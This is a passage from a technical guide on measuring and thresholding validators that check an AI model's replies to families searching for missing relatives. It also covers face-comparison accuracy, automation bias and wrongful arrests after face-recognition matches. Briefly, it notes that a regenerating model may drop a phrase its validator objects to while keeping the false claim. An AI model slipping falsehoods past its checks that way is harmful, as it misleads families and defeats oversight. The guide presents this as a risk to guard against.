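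The error ranged from 0.004 on citations to 0.055 on companies, so the stated probabilities were off by less than six percentage points on average. RoBERTa was slightly overconfident. The most effective correction was temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal score $z$ by a number $T$ before converting it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

A value of $T$ above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. With $T = 2$, for example, 99% becomes 91%. The researchers chose $T$ on separate validation data. The adjustment reduced the calibration error by up to 23.83% and did not change which pairs the model classified as matches.

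The average calibration error can be low even when the probabilities for uncertain cases are unreliable. RoBERTa gave nearly every pair a probability close to 0 or 1, so those pairs dominated the average. In the worst group of product pairs, the stated probability and the true share of matches differed by 93 percentage points. That group contained few pairs, but the charity would most want a reliable number for uncertain cases such as R-2207.

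Calibration also depends on how common true matches are. In the company data, 25% of the pairs matched. Suppose a matcher trained on similar data gives a pair a 99% probability of matching. The evidence has raised the odds of a match from 1:3 to 99:1, a likelihood ratio of 297. In a search where only one record in 5,000 was right, the same evidence would give a probability of 5.6%. A charity that bought this matcher would have to recalibrate it on its own searches.

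#### When two matchers agree that there is no match

Confidence in a match is also a poor guide to confidence that no match exists. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) gave two language models 2,000 payment descriptions. For each description, both models had to pick the right business from about 20 candidates or report that none fitted. The researchers kept an answer only when both models agreed.

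When both picked the same business, they were right 99.47% of the time according to expert labels. When both answered "no match", they were right only 93.38% of the time (the correct business was on the list in 46 of 695 cases). The software also converted any choice below a confidence threshold into "no match". Raising that threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 increased wrong "no match" answers from 46 to 87.

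The application therefore must not treat a score below a strict threshold for confirming a match as proof that no match exists. If the charity's matcher gives R-2207 a low score, the application should report a possible lead or an incomplete check rather than "No record found", which would present uncertainty about the match as a claim about Daniel.

### Comparing faces with a multimodal model

Because the date of birth is missing, someone might try comparing photographs instead. The sister could send a picture of Daniel, and a hospital could send one of its patient. A multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images, could then compare the two pictures and report whether they show the same man.

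Dedicated face recognition systems convert each face into an embedding and measure the distance between the two embeddings. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) gave open multimodal models the same tests used for these systems. The models answered yes or no to whether two photographs showed the same person. Half of the pairs did, so guessing would score 50%.

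Across six sets of photographs, the best multimodal model averaged 81.10% and a dedicated system averaged 97.31%. The gap was wider for pairs of photographs taken about 30 years apart, on which the same multimodal model scored 66.03% and the dedicated system 98.28%. Matching a person to an old family photograph would be a milder version of this problem.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also tested the better models on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), a collection that sorts people into four groups. The table shows the multimodal model with the highest average accuracy, another that its developers had adapted for faces, and two dedicated face recognition systems.

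| System | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley2 (multimodal) | 63.5% | 68.8% | 75.6% | 70.3% |
| FaceLLM-8B (multimodal, adapted for faces) | 66.0% | 66.8% | 68.8% | 66.0% |
| Dedicated system trained on synthetic faces | 88.3% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 78.0% |
| Dedicated system trained on real faces | 98.3% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.2% |

The last row may overstate how well the dedicated system performs, because RFW's pictures come from MS-Celeb, the collection that system was trained on. The system trained on synthetic faces did not have this advantage and still beat every multimodal model in every group.

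#### Error rates by group

In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked models for a score from 0 to 100 instead of yes or no, which let them vary the threshold for a match. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a model accepts pairs of different people as often as it rejects pairs of the same person. They used RFW and a second collection, IJB-C, which has many more images of each person. The table shows the two most accurate models and labels RFW's Asian and Indian groups "East Asian" and "South Asian".

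| Model and collection | African | Caucasian | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B, IJB-C | 4.65% | 5.53% | 4.31% | 3.98% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, IJB-C | 6.34% | 9.14% | 7.49% | 5.97% |
| FaceLLM-8B, RFW | 35.25% | 27.87% | 21.23% | 29.13% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, RFW | 39.63% | 34.57% | 24.40% | 34.13% |

On IJB-C, Caucasian faces had the highest error rate in five of the eight models with usable results, while on RFW, African faces had the highest in all eight. A buyer who saw only one of these tests could misjudge which group a model serves worst. The gaps between men and women, which the researchers could measure only on IJB-C, were smaller. FaceLLM-8B had an error rate of 4.82% for men and 5.37% for women.

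These rates were calculated with a separate threshold for each group, but an application would normally use one for everybody. With a single threshold on RFW, FaceLLM-8B's false match rate was 4.8 times as high for the worst-affected group as for the least affected. The published differences imply rates of roughly 61% and 13%. Similar error rates across groups don't alone make a model suitable, since the model with the smallest gap on RFW performed close to chance for every group.

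A strict threshold makes false matches rarer but rejects most true ones. At a false match rate of 0.1% on IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B recognised only 24% of true pairs. A search of 50,000 patient photographs at that setting would still return photographs of about 50 strangers, and would probably miss Daniel.

Both studies covered only open models, most of them small, and the 2026 study used a single prompt. Leading commercial models may do better, but Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could not test any because the licences of the photograph collections did not allow it. A charity therefore has no comparable figures for the assistant it is most likely to rent.

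Brothers and cousins can look alike as well as share a surname, so even an accurate face comparison would not be fully independent of the other evidence. A resemblance between Daniel and the patient adds less if the patient might be a relative. The charity could let a dedicated system suggest which wards to phone, provided the hospital and the families agree to this use of the photographs. The verdict for R-2207 should stay at `some_details_shared` even if the resemblance is close.

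## Measuring a validator and setting its threshold

Entailment models, model judges and record matchers all make mistakes, and their published error rates come from other people's data. The charity therefore has to measure two error rates for its own validator. The miss rate is the share of false confirmations, such as an incorrect "We have found your brother", that the validator lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of correct replies that it flags.

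### Building a test set

A test set should start with a random sample of the assistant's real replies. For each one, the charity saves the enquiry, the records the search returned and the tool receipts. Staff then label the reply by comparing it with that evidence. They should ignore what happened later, because a guess that turns out to be right is still a false confirmation. They should label each reply before seeing the validator's verdict, which might sway them.

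The charity sends whole replies, so it should count errors per reply. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, gives an example in which the same detector output scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the people who labelled the errors marked characters, words, names or sentences. The charity can't learn much from a vendor's score without knowing what the vendor counted.

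Labelling mistakes can greatly inflate a validator's measured miss rate when false confirmations are rare. Suppose a sample of 10,000 replies contains 200 false confirmations, and staff wrongly label 1% of the 9,800 correct replies, or 98, as false too. A validator with a 5% false alarm rate will rightly pass about 93 of those 98, but each will count as a miss, so a true miss rate of 10% will look like 38%. A second person should therefore check every reply labelled as a false confirmation. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also reports that wrong labels hindered the detectors it tested.

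A random sample will contain few examples of the rarer errors, so staff have to add some deliberately. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives the usual reasons: natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models and cost a lot to label. If the assistant invents a phone call to a ward only twice a month, staff could take 100 correct replies and add an invented call to each.

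The charity should report results for each kind of error separately. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), Llama 3 70B, an older open model, caught 49% of planted errors in dollar amounts and 71% of those in percentages. Its overall score therefore depended on how many of each the test included.

The set also needs near misses, such as a reply that treats another man named D. Osei as the missing person. Some should be correct replies that look suspicious, such as "This is not a confirmed match." *LatentAudit* (2026) tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It distinguished supported answers from contradictions much more cleanly than from partly supported answers, and its errors clustered where the answer shared many words with an incomplete source. R-2207 is also an incomplete source.

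In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test set that the charity could copy on a smaller scale. It tests a detector that looks for errors in the mathematical models that language models write from descriptions of business problems. The set has 484 correct examples to measure false alarms, 1,266 planted errors to cover specific kinds of mistake, and 6,292 real outputs that experts labelled.

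Before adjusting the validator, the charity should set aside part of its test set. It can use the rest to choose the validator's prompt and threshold, and keep the held-out part for the final measurement only. If it tried 50 thresholds and reported the best score on the same replies, part of that score would be due to luck. All replies about one missing person should go in the same part, or staff could tune the validator on one message about Daniel and test it on a near copy. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends a stricter test: tuning a detector on one dataset and evaluating it on another.

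### Why planted errors can flatter a validator

Belikova and Rykov sort test errors by origin. Natural errors arise when a model does its ordinary task. Semi-natural errors also come from the model, but researchers provoke them, for example by withholding a document the model needs. Synthetic errors are inserted deliberately. Belikova and Rykov warn that a validator that does well on synthetic errors may not do well on natural ones, because the test may reflect how its makers created the errors.

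In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a detector that combined embedding similarity, an entailment model and a comparison of individual words, with its threshold set to catch about 95% of hallucinations. The detector raised no false alarms when the errors were planted by swapping in answers from other questions. However, it flagged 88% of the correct replies in RAGTruth, a collection of replies from six language models with their natural errors labelled.

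Planted errors can be hard to catch. On another collection, HaluEval, the same method flagged every correct reply. Sinha describes HaluEval's errors as real, but Belikova and Rykov class them as synthetic because its makers had a model generate hallucinated answers and then filtered them. If they are right, Sinha's easiest and hardest tests both used planted errors, and the subtlety of the errors mattered more than their source. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) likewise found that more severe errors were easier to detect.

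A planted test set can also make a validator look too accurate if errors are more common in it than in real use. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to add false claims about the reviewed papers to real scientific peer reviews, then trained Qwen3-32B to find them. On planted reviews from a conference outside its training data, 87% of the detector's flags were right. Two experts then read 1,161 unaltered reviews and found 20 in which the reviewer had made such an error. The detector caught all 20 but also flagged 252 sound reviews, so only 7% of its flags were right.

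Most of that drop came from errors being much rarer in the real reviews, where 1.7% contained one, than in the planted reviews, where about half did. The false alarm rate also rose, from about 13% (calculated from the published scores) to 22%, but even at 13%, only about one flag in eight would have been right. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, caught 17 of the 20 errors and raised three false alarms.

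The charity can produce semi-natural errors with little effort by adapting the deletion test for validators. It removes both the date of birth and the hospital's confirmation, then gives the assistant the original enquiry again. Any false confirmation that results will be in the assistant's own words, which staff would find hard to imitate.

### One month of replies

Suppose the charity's assistant writes 10,000 replies in a month, 200 of which are false confirmations. The validator has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

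| | False confirmations | Correct replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Released | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The validator catches nine in ten false confirmations, but only 27% of its flags are right. Correct replies outnumber false confirmations by 49 to 1, so the small share of correct replies it flags outnumbers the false confirmations it catches.

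Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure of this validator. It is right on 94.9% of replies, but a program that passed every reply would be right on 98% without catching any errors.

If 1,600 of the 10,000 replies are false confirmations after a flood, the same validator flags 1,860 replies, and 77% of those flags are right. Staff who judged the validator by that percentage would think it had improved, but it would also release 160 false confirmations, eight times as many as before.

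### Adding a second validator

A second validator could check the 9,330 replies that the first one released. If it also misses 10% of false confirmations, and its mistakes are independent of the first validator's, it will miss two of the remaining 20. The combined miss rate is 10% of 10%, or 1% of the original 200 false confirmations.

That multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. In general, the number that gets through is

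$$N \times P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

where $N$ is the number of false confirmations. The last term is the second validator's miss rate on the cases that the first has already missed. If it misses half of those, ten false confirmations get through instead of two. Its miss rate on all 200 could still be 10%, with ten misses among the first validator's 20 and ten among the other 180.

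Models often share errors, so the charity should assume that this last term is higher than the advertised miss rate. Even different detection methods probably miss some of the same errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that errors a model repeated confidently were harder to detect both by comparing repeated answers and by examining how the model had produced a single answer.

To measure the overlap, the charity can run both validators on the same labelled false confirmations and count how many both miss. With 200 false confirmations, the estimate will be rough, because the first validator will miss only about 20. If the second misses ten of those, its true miss rate on such cases could be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

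A second validator also raises more false alarms. If its errors were independent of the first validator's, it would flag about 484 of the released replies, and 18 of these would be false confirmations. Staff would have to read about 27 flagged replies for each false confirmation caught.

### Choosing a release threshold from costs

Many validators give a score instead of a yes or no, so the charity has to decide how high the score must be before it releases a reply. Let $p$ be the probability that the reply is correct, $C_F$ the harm from releasing a false confirmation and $C_T$ the harm from withholding a true one. Withholding does harm because a family may spend another night not knowing that their relative is safe in hospital.

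Releasing the reply costs $(1-p)C_F$ on average, and withholding it costs $pC_T$. Releasing is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_T}$$

If a false confirmation is 99 times as bad as withholding a true one, the threshold is 99/100, or 99%. Kalai and colleagues' confidence target follows the same rule.

The formula works only with calibrated scores. Suppose 1,000 replies score 99% but only 900 are correct. Releasing them all would produce 100 false confirmations at a cost of 99 each, or 9,900. Withholding them all would cost 900. The overconfident scores would lead the charity to choose the option that costs 11 times as much.

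If the scores are not calibrated, the charity can try several thresholds on labelled replies and add up the costs. This needs only scores that tend to be higher for correct replies. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes the threshold for accepting an answer on held-out data, and claims no formal guarantee for the result. Here are four possible settings for the invented month, with the cost of withholding a true reply counted as 1:

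| Setting | Miss rate | False alarm rate | False confirmations released | Correct replies withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 2% | 40 | 196 | 4,156 |
| Moderate | 10% | 5% | 20 | 490 | 2,470 |
| Strict | 5% | 15% | 10 | 1,470 | 2,460 |
| Very strict | 2% | 30% | 4 | 2,940 | 3,336 |

The moderate and strict settings cost almost the same, so the charity could let the number of available caseworkers decide between them.

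#### When the costs have no common scale

The charity's trustees may refuse to say that wrongly telling a mother her son is safe is exactly 99 times as bad as a delay, but they only need to agree on a range for this ratio. In the table above, the moderate setting results in the least total harm when the ratio is between about 15 and 98, and the strict setting does when it is between 98 and 245.

If they cannot agree even on that, they can set a limit on the worse error and choose the setting that stays within it with the fewest false alarms. A limit of ten false confirmations a month would lead to the strict setting, which withholds 1,470 replies. The charity could then ask whether families can bear that many delays.

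Different statements can have different thresholds. For `identity_confirmed`, which the specification reserves for caseworkers, no score is high enough.

### How much testing a strong claim needs

A vendor may claim that its validator misses fewer than one false confirmation in 1,000. If the true miss rate is $r$, the chance of catching all of $n$ independent false confirmations is $(1-r)^n$. The charity can ask how large $n$ must be before a validator with a miss rate of 0.1% would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score:

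$$0.999^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994$$

Catching all of about 3,000 false claims in a test supports a miss rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the validator misses one, the test needs about 4,700 false claims to support the same bound.

Doctors use a shortcut for the same problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that when a complication has not occurred in $n$ patients, its true rate could still be as high as $3/n$. If a validator catches all 300 false confirmations in a test, we can therefore conclude only that its miss rate is probably below 1%. The rule is meant for samples of more than 30, so the exact formula is better for the 20 real errors in the test by Lin and colleagues. It gives an upper limit of about 14% for the miss rate.

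The cases must also be independent. If staff write 60 false confirmations and reword each one 50 times, the resulting 3,000 sentences may provide little more evidence than the original 60. In the worst case, the validator either catches or misses all 50 versions of each one, and a perfect score supports only a miss rate below about 5%.

At 200 false confirmations a month, the charity would need 15 months to collect 3,000 real ones, and staff would have to label 150,000 replies to find them all. Planting errors is faster, but then the claim covers only errors like the planted ones.

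Checking a sample of released replies takes less work but provides little information at first. In the invented month, a random sample of 500 released replies would contain about one false confirmation on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. Finding none would show only that fewer than about 0.6% of released replies were false, so 56 families a month could still be receiving false confirmations.

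### Conformal methods

Conformal methods choose a threshold from labelled examples in a way that bounds an error rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. To limit its miss rate to 10%, the charity could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 199 false confirmations that nobody used to build or tune the validator.
2. Run the validator on them to get a suspicion score for each, with higher scores for replies that seem less supported.
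3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the 20th lowest score as the threshold, and flag every new reply that scores at least as high.

The 199 scores create 200 positions where the next score could fall, from below the lowest to above the highest. If the next false confirmation comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of them. Twenty of these positions are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 10%. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new case with any of the old ones would not change the probabilities.

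With $n$ examples and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down. A permitted miss rate of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 examples.

The conformal method needs only 999 examples, rather than 3,000, because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the miss rate averaged over all the sets of 999 examples that the charity might have collected. About 37% of those sets would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 0.1%. With 3,000 examples and the lowest score as the threshold, this would happen only about 5% of the time.

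#### From whole replies to single claims

Mohri and Hashimoto applied the idea to long answers in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their method splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. To set the threshold, developers take a set of labelled answers and find, for each, the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. In this method, a claim counts as true when the reference facts imply it (*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, 2025). With 99 labelled answers and a target of 90%, developers would use the 90th lowest threshold. A new answer, once filtered, then has at least a 90% chance of containing only true claims.

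In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an empty answer counts as fully factual, so the filter can meet its target by deleting everything. They tested the method on biographies, maths problems and search questions, and found that strict targets often produced answers of little use. They therefore recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough to answer the question.

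Sinha's threshold, also conformal, caught 94.5% of hallucinations on RAGTruth, close to its 95% target, but it also flagged 88% of the correct replies. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that a stricter threshold alone cannot compensate for an unreliable score.

Deletion could also remove a warning from the charity's message. The filter could cut "We do not know whether this is him" and keep "A record shares some details with your brother", which is true but could mislead the sister on its own. For a short reply, withholding the whole message is safer.

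Chen and colleagues found that an entailment model often matched or beat a language model as the scorer while needing less than a hundredth of the computation, which is encouraging for small organisations.

#### Why the guarantee holds only on average

A validator with an overall miss rate of 10% can have very different miss rates for different groups. Suppose nine in ten false confirmations concern people whose names the register spells consistently, and the validator misses 5% of those. If it misses 55% of the rest, the overall rate is still 10%. Families whose names come from another alphabet would bear most of the risk. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that accuracy for any one subject area or user may differ considerably from the target. The charity could set a separate threshold for each group, but it would need enough labelled cases from each.

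#### When the cases change

Exchangeability fails when new cases differ from the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues set thresholds for answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using claims that GPT-4 had written. The share of fully factual answers could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on maths problems. Some entailment scorers still met the target, but they deleted many more true claims.

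The researchers then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Factuality fell sharply as the share rose. Adding enough false claims to the labelled data brought factuality back to the target, but many more answers were empty. Adding too few left factuality well below the target. A charity that set its threshold in a quiet month could see the same drop in factuality after a flood if the share of unsupported claims jumped.

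The guarantee also depends on the labels. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a language model to decide which claims were factual, and cautions that systematic errors in those labels can make the target less meaningful in practice. It also used subsets of only 60 questions, so its percentages are imprecise. If a model labels the charity's examples and accepts "D. Osei" as Daniel, the threshold will limit disagreement with that model, but false matches will still get through.

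### Monitoring after a change

A new model, a reworded prompt or a different register can make earlier measurements out of date. Chen and colleagues name three changes that can make new cases differ from the labelled ones: changes to the wording of questions, the model that writes the answers and the software that splits them into claims.

The right test depends on what has changed. If the charity replaces the validator, it can run the new one on the replies that staff have already labelled. If it changes the assistant's model or prompt, those labels are not enough, because the new assistant will write different sentences. The charity should run the new assistant on the saved enquiries and records, then label its replies. If the charity changes the register, it needs new cases, because different fields may be blank or every unknown birthday may be recorded as 1 January.

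Counting flags each week is easy and will reveal a breakdown, such as a validator that has stopped running, but it can fail to reveal a large rise in the miss rate. In the invented month, the validator flags about 168 replies a week, and ordinary variation would keep nearly every week between 130 and 205. If a new model worded its false confirmations differently and the validator's miss rate rose from 10% to 40%, flags would fall only to about 153 a week, still within that range. The number of false confirmations reaching families would rise from five a week to 20.

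If staff labelled 500 randomly chosen released replies each week, they would find about 17 false confirmations in four weeks instead of about four, which would expose the change. The charity should also run a fixed set of labelled replies through the validator every day, because a supplier may update a hosted model without changing its name. If the validator starts to pass false confirmations in this set that it caught the day before, the cause is a change in the validator rather than in the enquiries.

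Four weeks is a long time to send families unreliable messages. Before switching, the charity can run the new model alongside the old one and have staff label the new model's replies without sending them to families. It should also keep the old model and prompt available, so that it can return to them the same day if the labels show a rise in misses.

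## What happens after a check: blocking, retrying and human review

When the validator blocks "We have found your brother", Daniel's sister is still waiting for an answer. The charity can respond in five ways.

| Response | What the sister receives | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reply | Nothing, or a notice that no answer is available | She may take the silence for bad news |
| Replace it with a fixed sentence | The permitted wording for the verdict, at once | The wording may leave out something she needs |
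| Request more evidence | An interim sentence, then an answer when the hospital responds | Hours, perhaps a night |
| Regenerate the reply | A new draft within seconds | A greater risk of a false confirmation |
| Send it to a person | An interim sentence, then a caseworker's decision | As long as the queue takes |

An application can combine these options. For R-2207, it should send the fixed sentence for `some_details_shared` straight away and ask a caseworker to phone the ward. Having a person review every flagged reply would be slow. At ten minutes each, the 670 replies flagged in the invented month would take about 112 hours, and the 1,860 flagged after a flood would take 310 hours.

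### The harm of withholding a true match

Suppose St Anne's has confirmed that its patient is Daniel, but the validator wrongly flags the message that would tell his sister, so she spends another night searching. Staff on the ward have no relative to ask about his allergies, and they may discharge him before she arrives.

The charity can limit this harm by withholding only the claim in doubt. If the patient's identity is uncertain, the sister can still have the hospital's name and the ward's phone number. The software should also set a deadline for each review. If nobody has looked at the reply within two hours, it can send her an update and move the case up the queue. Caseworkers should first review cases where a hospital has already confirmed the patient, because those are the most likely to be true matches held up by mistake.

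### Why retrying until a reply passes is dangerous

Regenerating looks like the cheapest response, since it takes seconds and needs no staff. But each new draft gives the validator another chance to miss a false claim. If every draft is false, the validator has a miss rate of $r$ and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ drafts gets through is:

$$1 - (1 - r)^k$$

With a miss rate of 10%, that gives:

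| Maximum drafts | Chance that a false draft gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

In the hypothetical month, the validator released 20 of 200 false confirmations. If the application allowed five drafts and the model repeated the false claim in each, about 82 of the 200 would reach families.

Drafts from the same prompt are rarely fully independent. If all five have nearly the same wording, the validator will probably catch all of them or miss all of them, and the risk stays near 10%. Asking the model to word each attempt differently therefore raises the risk. Passing on the validator's objection can also raise it, because the model may drop the offending phrase but keep the claim, as the Taboo players did when they found other ways to convey a forbidden idea.

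Some drafts may be honest, of course. If a share $q$ of drafts are false, the validator's false alarm rate is $f$ and the application retries without limit, the chance that the reply it finally releases is false is:

$$\frac{qr}{qr + (1-q)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a checker misses 10% of false drafts and wrongly blocks 5% of true ones, and the system retries until a draft passes. If 2% of drafts are false, only 0.2% of final replies will be false. If the record cannot settle the question and 80% of drafts are false, 30% of final replies will be false. With a single attempt in that second case, the system would release a false reply 8% of the time and withhold the reply 73% of the time. Retrying turns many of those safe refusals into false confirmations.

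The charity should therefore allow one retry, and only after something has changed. It might repair a failed search, query another register or get the date of birth from the ward. If the evidence is unchanged, the application should send the fixed sentence. The exception is a formatting error, such as a badly written date, where a retry is reasonable if the correct value is already in the record. The charity should also measure the miss rate of the whole loop, including retries, because a test that gives the validator only one draft per enquiry will understate it.

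### Two arrests after face recognition

Human review helps only if the person checks something the machine has not. Police officers using face recognition have failed to do this in well-documented cases. These systems, which are not language models, compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database and return the most similar faces, and officers decide what to do with the result.

#### Angela Lipps

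A woman used a fake ID in thefts involving several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on the ID through face recognition software, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. This account comes from Lipps's lawsuit, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

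West Fargo passed the lead to Fargo's detectives. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that the detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photographs. He pointed out that a person who uses a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it. Even a correct match would therefore have identified only the person in the ID photo.

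According to the complaint, Lipps differed from the woman on the surveillance video in build, facial features and tattoos. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail* reports that no bank witness had identified her and that the detective who requested the warrant had not corroborated the lead. West Fargo police, who had the same match, told MPR News that they lacked the evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

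Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home and her car. The false lead may not explain all of her detention, because a Tennessee jail held her for several months while Tennessee authorities resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case.

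#### Jalil Richardson

In April 2025, a man told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. Investigators ran surveillance footage through face recognition software, which pointed to Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. His wife said officers described him as an "85% match", according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home, job*.

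The officers then showed photographs to the buyer and the buyer's brother. The State Attorney's Office told Action News Jax that the 85% match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause, the standard of evidence for an arrest. But Richardson's time cards showed he was at work almost 400 miles away when the thief sold the car. His family lost their home, and he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and about 50 more in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

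The sheriff's office denied that the software had decided the case, calling face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox for investigators" (Reason, *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, 2026). The only other investigative step that Reason could identify was the photo lineup, and its result depended heavily on the face recognition result.

### How a lineup can repeat the software's error

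In a photo lineup, a witness views the suspect's photo alongside photos of people known to be innocent, called fillers. Face recognition software selects people who resemble the culprit. Police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so an innocent suspect is likely to look more like the culprit than any filler does. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for another man arrested after a Jacksonville search, argues that the witness's choice "does not corroborate" the match but "merely repeats it".

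The likelihood ratio used for matching records shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time and an innocent suspect 10% of the time. An identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the software has chosen the innocent suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, witnesses might pick him 40% of the time, and the identification multiplies the odds by only 1.5. (These percentages are invented.)

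According to the complaint, police in the United States have made 15 publicly known wrongful arrests after false face recognition matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a lineup. The count includes only known failures, so it does not show how often a lineup misleads the police.

A caseworker could make the same mistake by phoning St Anne's and asking, "Is your patient Daniel Osei, born 14 March 1985?" A busy nurse looking at "D. Osei, about 40" might say yes. The caseworker should ask for the patient's full name and date of birth, and how the hospital learned them, before giving any of Daniel's details.

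### "Investigative lead only"

Police forces had written rules against treating a facial recognition match as proof. Detroit's 2019 policy stated that a result "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION OF ANY SUBJECT". The International Association of Chiefs of Police called a result "a strong clue, and nothing more". Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, quotes both warnings and argues that they have failed. In one of his examples, a Louisiana agency's contract with the software company Clearview AI required officers to do further research. The officers still obtained a warrant based only on a false match, and Randal Quran Reid, who had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail.

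The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) is the widest check of whether police follow such rules. Reporters identified 75 departments that used face recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records of 23 were detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated a match. Fifteen of those 23 had arrested people without independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. The count shows that breaches were widespread, but the 23 departments are not a random sample, and the count doesn't show what share of each department's arrests lacked independent evidence.

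Christopher Gatlin was one of those arrested. Police near St Louis suspected him of assaulting a security guard. The guard had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. He first set Gatlin's photograph aside and pointed to another man, but the detectives kept questioning him until he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

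In another case, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as a customer in a Miami bank's video, but the police wrongly concluded that he had cashed a fraudulent cheque. He had cashed a legitimate cheque on the same day that somebody else cashed the fraudulent one, and a time stamp would have cleared him.

Vague instructions explain some of these failures. The police in Jacksonville Beach called matches "strictly investigative leads", but according to the ACLU complaint, their policy did not specify what officers had to check before requesting a warrant. They arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant. The suspect was said to be a regular customer there, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. A usable rule would list the required checks, such as where the matched person was at the time, and block the warrant application until someone had recorded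 the answers.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion and to discount evidence against it. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) ran three experiments that asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with an on-screen label suggesting an answer. Most labels were right, but some were wrong or read "unresolved". People were less accurate in all three experiments when the label was wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment of this kind in which 60% of the labels were right and 20% were wrong. Participants followed the labels despite instructions to ignore them.

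A colleague's opinion can also influence a reviewer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 376 volunteers rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some saw an earlier decision about each pair, and others saw none. The earlier decision shifted people's judgements by a similar amount whether they were told it came from a computer or a person. A second caseworker who can see the first one's verdict is therefore not an independent check.

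The way software presents its result also affects how people review it. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*, ran three experiments in which only 10% of the face pairs showed different people. Participants saw the real output of a system that was right every time. Those who saw only its decision were as accurate as those who saw its similarity score, but they leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Nobody equalled the system's perfect accuracy, so participants must sometimes have overruled it when it was right, which is a different failure from automation bias.

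That result seems to favour showing reviewers a score, but people may read a bare "85% match" as an 85% chance that the suspect is the culprit. The percentage measures how similar two images are, and if the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, whatever the score. A caseworker would learn more from a list of the fields that agree, conflict or are missing.

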